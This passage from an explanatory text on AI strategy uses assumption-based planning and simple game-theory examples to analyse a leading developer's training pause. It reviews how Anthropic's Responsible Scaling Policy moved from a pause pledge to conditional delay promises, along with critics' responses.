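Anthropic made its training delay of November 2026 depend on safety work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company wanted to improve safety and alignment before training its next generation of models. Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. On these terms, losing some of its lead doesn't by itself end the delay, but there is also no limit on how much of the lead Anthropic would give up.

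### Planning around assumptions

The leader's plan depends on beliefs about the follower that may be wrong. RAND researchers developed a method for this problem in work for the US Army, and James Dewar explains it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, then look for those that are both *load-bearing* (the plan would need major changes if they failed) and *vulnerable* (they could plausibly fail while the plan is in use).

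If an assumption is vulnerable, the planners can take *shaping actions* to make it more likely to stay true and *hedging actions* to prepare in case it fails. They also choose *signposts*, observable events that would show the assumption is becoming less reliable.

One load-bearing assumption behind the pause is that the follower won't work much faster. To shape the follower's response, the leader could let inspectors confirm that the pause is real, so that the follower doesn't rush to match an imagined secret project. As a hedge, the leader could divide the safety work into parts, so that even a two-month pause produces something useful. A large order for chips, or a move of the follower's staff from products to research, might be a signpost that the assumption is failing.

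When a strategy can change its own regime, planners should ask whether the plan itself, as well as outside events, could make an assumption fail. For example, the leader might hedge by keeping a large training run ready to start, so that it can respond quickly if the follower speeds up. But the follower may take these preparations as a sign that the leader plans to resume early, and speed up for that reason. Dividing the safety work into parts is a hedge that protects the leader without alarming anyone.

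### How firmly should a developer bind itself?

A fixed promise to pause for four months would guarantee enough time for the safety work in the example, whatever the follower did. After the pause, the leader would be two points ahead if the follower had kept its speed, four points ahead if it had slowed by half, and level with it if it had worked 50 percent faster.

If the leader kept full discretion, it could avoid that last result by resuming early, but the follower would have little reason to expect the pause to continue. As a middle course, the leader might promise to stay paused for as long as the follower adds no computing power. This limits the danger to the leader and gives the follower a reason to hold back.

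Conditions can also reduce the loss from going first. In the earlier example of labs deciding whether to slow down, slowing together was worth 10 and slowing alone −5, so a lab needed more than a one in three chance that the others would follow. If it can withdraw as soon as it sees that they haven't, and slowing alone is then worth −1, it needs only a chance of more than one in eleven. But a lab has to be able to observe what the others do, and if every lab promises to slow down only after the others have, none of them will slow down.

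#### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic has tried different combinations of fixed, conditional and discretionary commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, published in 2023, set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

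The pledge was less firm than it sounded because it had an escape clause in a footnote, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In the first version, the clause covered only extreme emergencies, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a rival passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

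In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that other companies would adopt policies like its earlier one, and that models reaching the thresholds would persuade people of the dangers. It also knew that it probably couldn't provide the most demanding safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them. In Dewar's terms, publishing the policy was a shaping action, the thresholds were signposts, the escape clause was a hedge, and government help was a load-bearing assumption.

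Anthropic's policy partly had its intended effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and by early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had one, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic also says the policy pushed its own staff to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

The signposts were much harder to read than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and developers release more powerful models before such trials finish. The assumption about government help had failed too, because US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

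Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models.

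Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic also had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause. Some safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND researchers had found that protection against the most capable states' top-priority cyber operations was "currently not possible".

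#### What the new conditions require

Version 3.0 contains two conditional promises to delay:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a *highly capable* model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

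Under a third promise, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay to do this.

The first promise resembles the pause in the worked example, because the delay uses up the lead it depends on. It also has something like separate thresholds for starting and ending a delay. Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead before the promise applies, but once a delay has begun, the promise lasts until Anthropic stops believing it has that lead. An uncertain estimate of the lead therefore wouldn't have to start a delay or end one. But Anthropic doesn't define a "significant" lead in months, so outsiders can't easily tell when the promise has lapsed.

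The first promise may also rarely apply. A highly capable model is one that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Even if Anthropic had such a model, with leads as short as those Amodei describes, it would seldom have clear evidence that no other developer had one. The incentive problem also returns, because a company that doesn't want to delay now has a reason to doubt its own lead.

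If every developer adopted the second promise, either of two outcomes could sustain itself. All of them might take strong precautions, or none might, because nobody would have the evidence that makes the promise apply. Some developer would have to take precautions without waiting for the others.

#### Critics of the change

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, without adding Anthropic's new reports and roadmap.

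Anthropic justifies dropping its pledge by pointing to what its rivals might do, but it also claims that the original policy influenced them. If rivals copied the policy when Anthropic adopted it, some may copy the retreat. Anthropic should therefore treat that risk as a serious reason against dropping the pledge.

Williams and Freund also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and could have led others to act, whereas a report admitting that risks are too high would have less effect. Anthropic could reply that a pause based on ambiguous evidence might not persuade anyone either.

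On balance, however, they came to view the new version more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and if it had used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to understate how much its own model added to the risk. They preferred that Anthropic state its limits honestly rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep. But they wanted more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level. Unconditional promises suit these measures because they impose little burden and remain useful whatever rivals do.

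They also argued that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's legislative proposals in November partly address this criticism.

#### Discretion after the pledge

In April 2026, Anthropic gave itself more explicit room to pause by adding a statement to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where none of its conditional promises applied. The statement remains in the July version. Between February and July, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors fully offset the speedup. Anthropic conceded that the threshold had been hard to define in practice.

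The training delay in November seems to have been a use of this discretion. Amodei called it proactive and said no security incident had prompted it, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. So dropping the pledge did not stop Anthropic from slowing down. But rivals can infer little from these decisions about what it will do next time. Amodei also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but competitors can't check what he believes.

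Business Standard reports that OpenAI said its pause in September hurt it competitively, and that it called for common standards so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster ones. Such standards, if enforced, would remove much of the need for each company to make its promise conditional on the others.

### When can the analysis stop?

One objection to considering all these reactions is that they never end. The follower reacts to the leader, the leader reacts in turn, and an adviser who tries to anticipate every move may never recommend anything.

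Later reactions often matter less, however. Suppose each reaction pushes in the same direction as the one before and is 30 percent as large. The original change and the first two reactions make up 97 percent of the total effect, so the adviser can ignore the rest. If each reaction is as large as the last, the total keeps growing. The adviser can then conclude that the strategy could start an arms race without calculating each later reaction.

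A leader also can't avoid the choice by studying it. If it continues training while it spends three months on the question, it has chosen to keep going for those three months. The amount of analysis should depend on the stakes. A six-week delay that the leader can cut short needs much less than a decision to publish a model's weights.

The objection is correct that unlimited speculation is a danger, because anyone can defend or attack a strategy by imagining a reaction that suits their case. The second step of the procedure rules out many of these imagined reactions by requiring an actor, a motive, a means and a date for each.

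An adviser who leaves out feedback because it can't be measured is assuming that its effect is exactly zero, which is also an estimate. In the worked case, the adviser would then expect a pause of three months, too short for the safety work, and would reject it because its chance of a good outcome would be 55 percent, which is less than 60. Although the follower's three equally likely responses average out to no change in its speed, including them raises that chance to 62 percent, because the gain from finishing the work if the follower slows down outweighs the loss from a failed pause in the other two cases.

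The probabilities are invented, so a difference of two percentage points should carry little weight. The calculation is more useful for finding where the advice changes. With these outcomes, the pause is better if it has more than a 25 percent chance of lasting four months. The adviser only needs to judge whether the chance is clearly above or below that figure.

The leader can sometimes decide by knowing only the limits of the follower's response. The pause can last four months only if it slows the follower by at least a quarter. If good evidence indicates a reduction of between 30 and 60 percent, the leader can pause without knowing the exact figure. If the safety work needed only two months, the pause would be long enough unless the follower sped up by more than 50 percent. The leader could then pause if there were evidence that a chip shortage limits any increase to 30 percent.

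The same approach works for export controls. In the earlier chip example, the controls sharply reduced the rival's supply in year 3 at every rate of domestic growth, so an adviser who expects the decisive period that early doesn't need to know the rate. By year 12, the controls could leave the rival with fewer chips or more, so an adviser who expects the decisive period then would need a much better estimate of domestic growth before recommending them.
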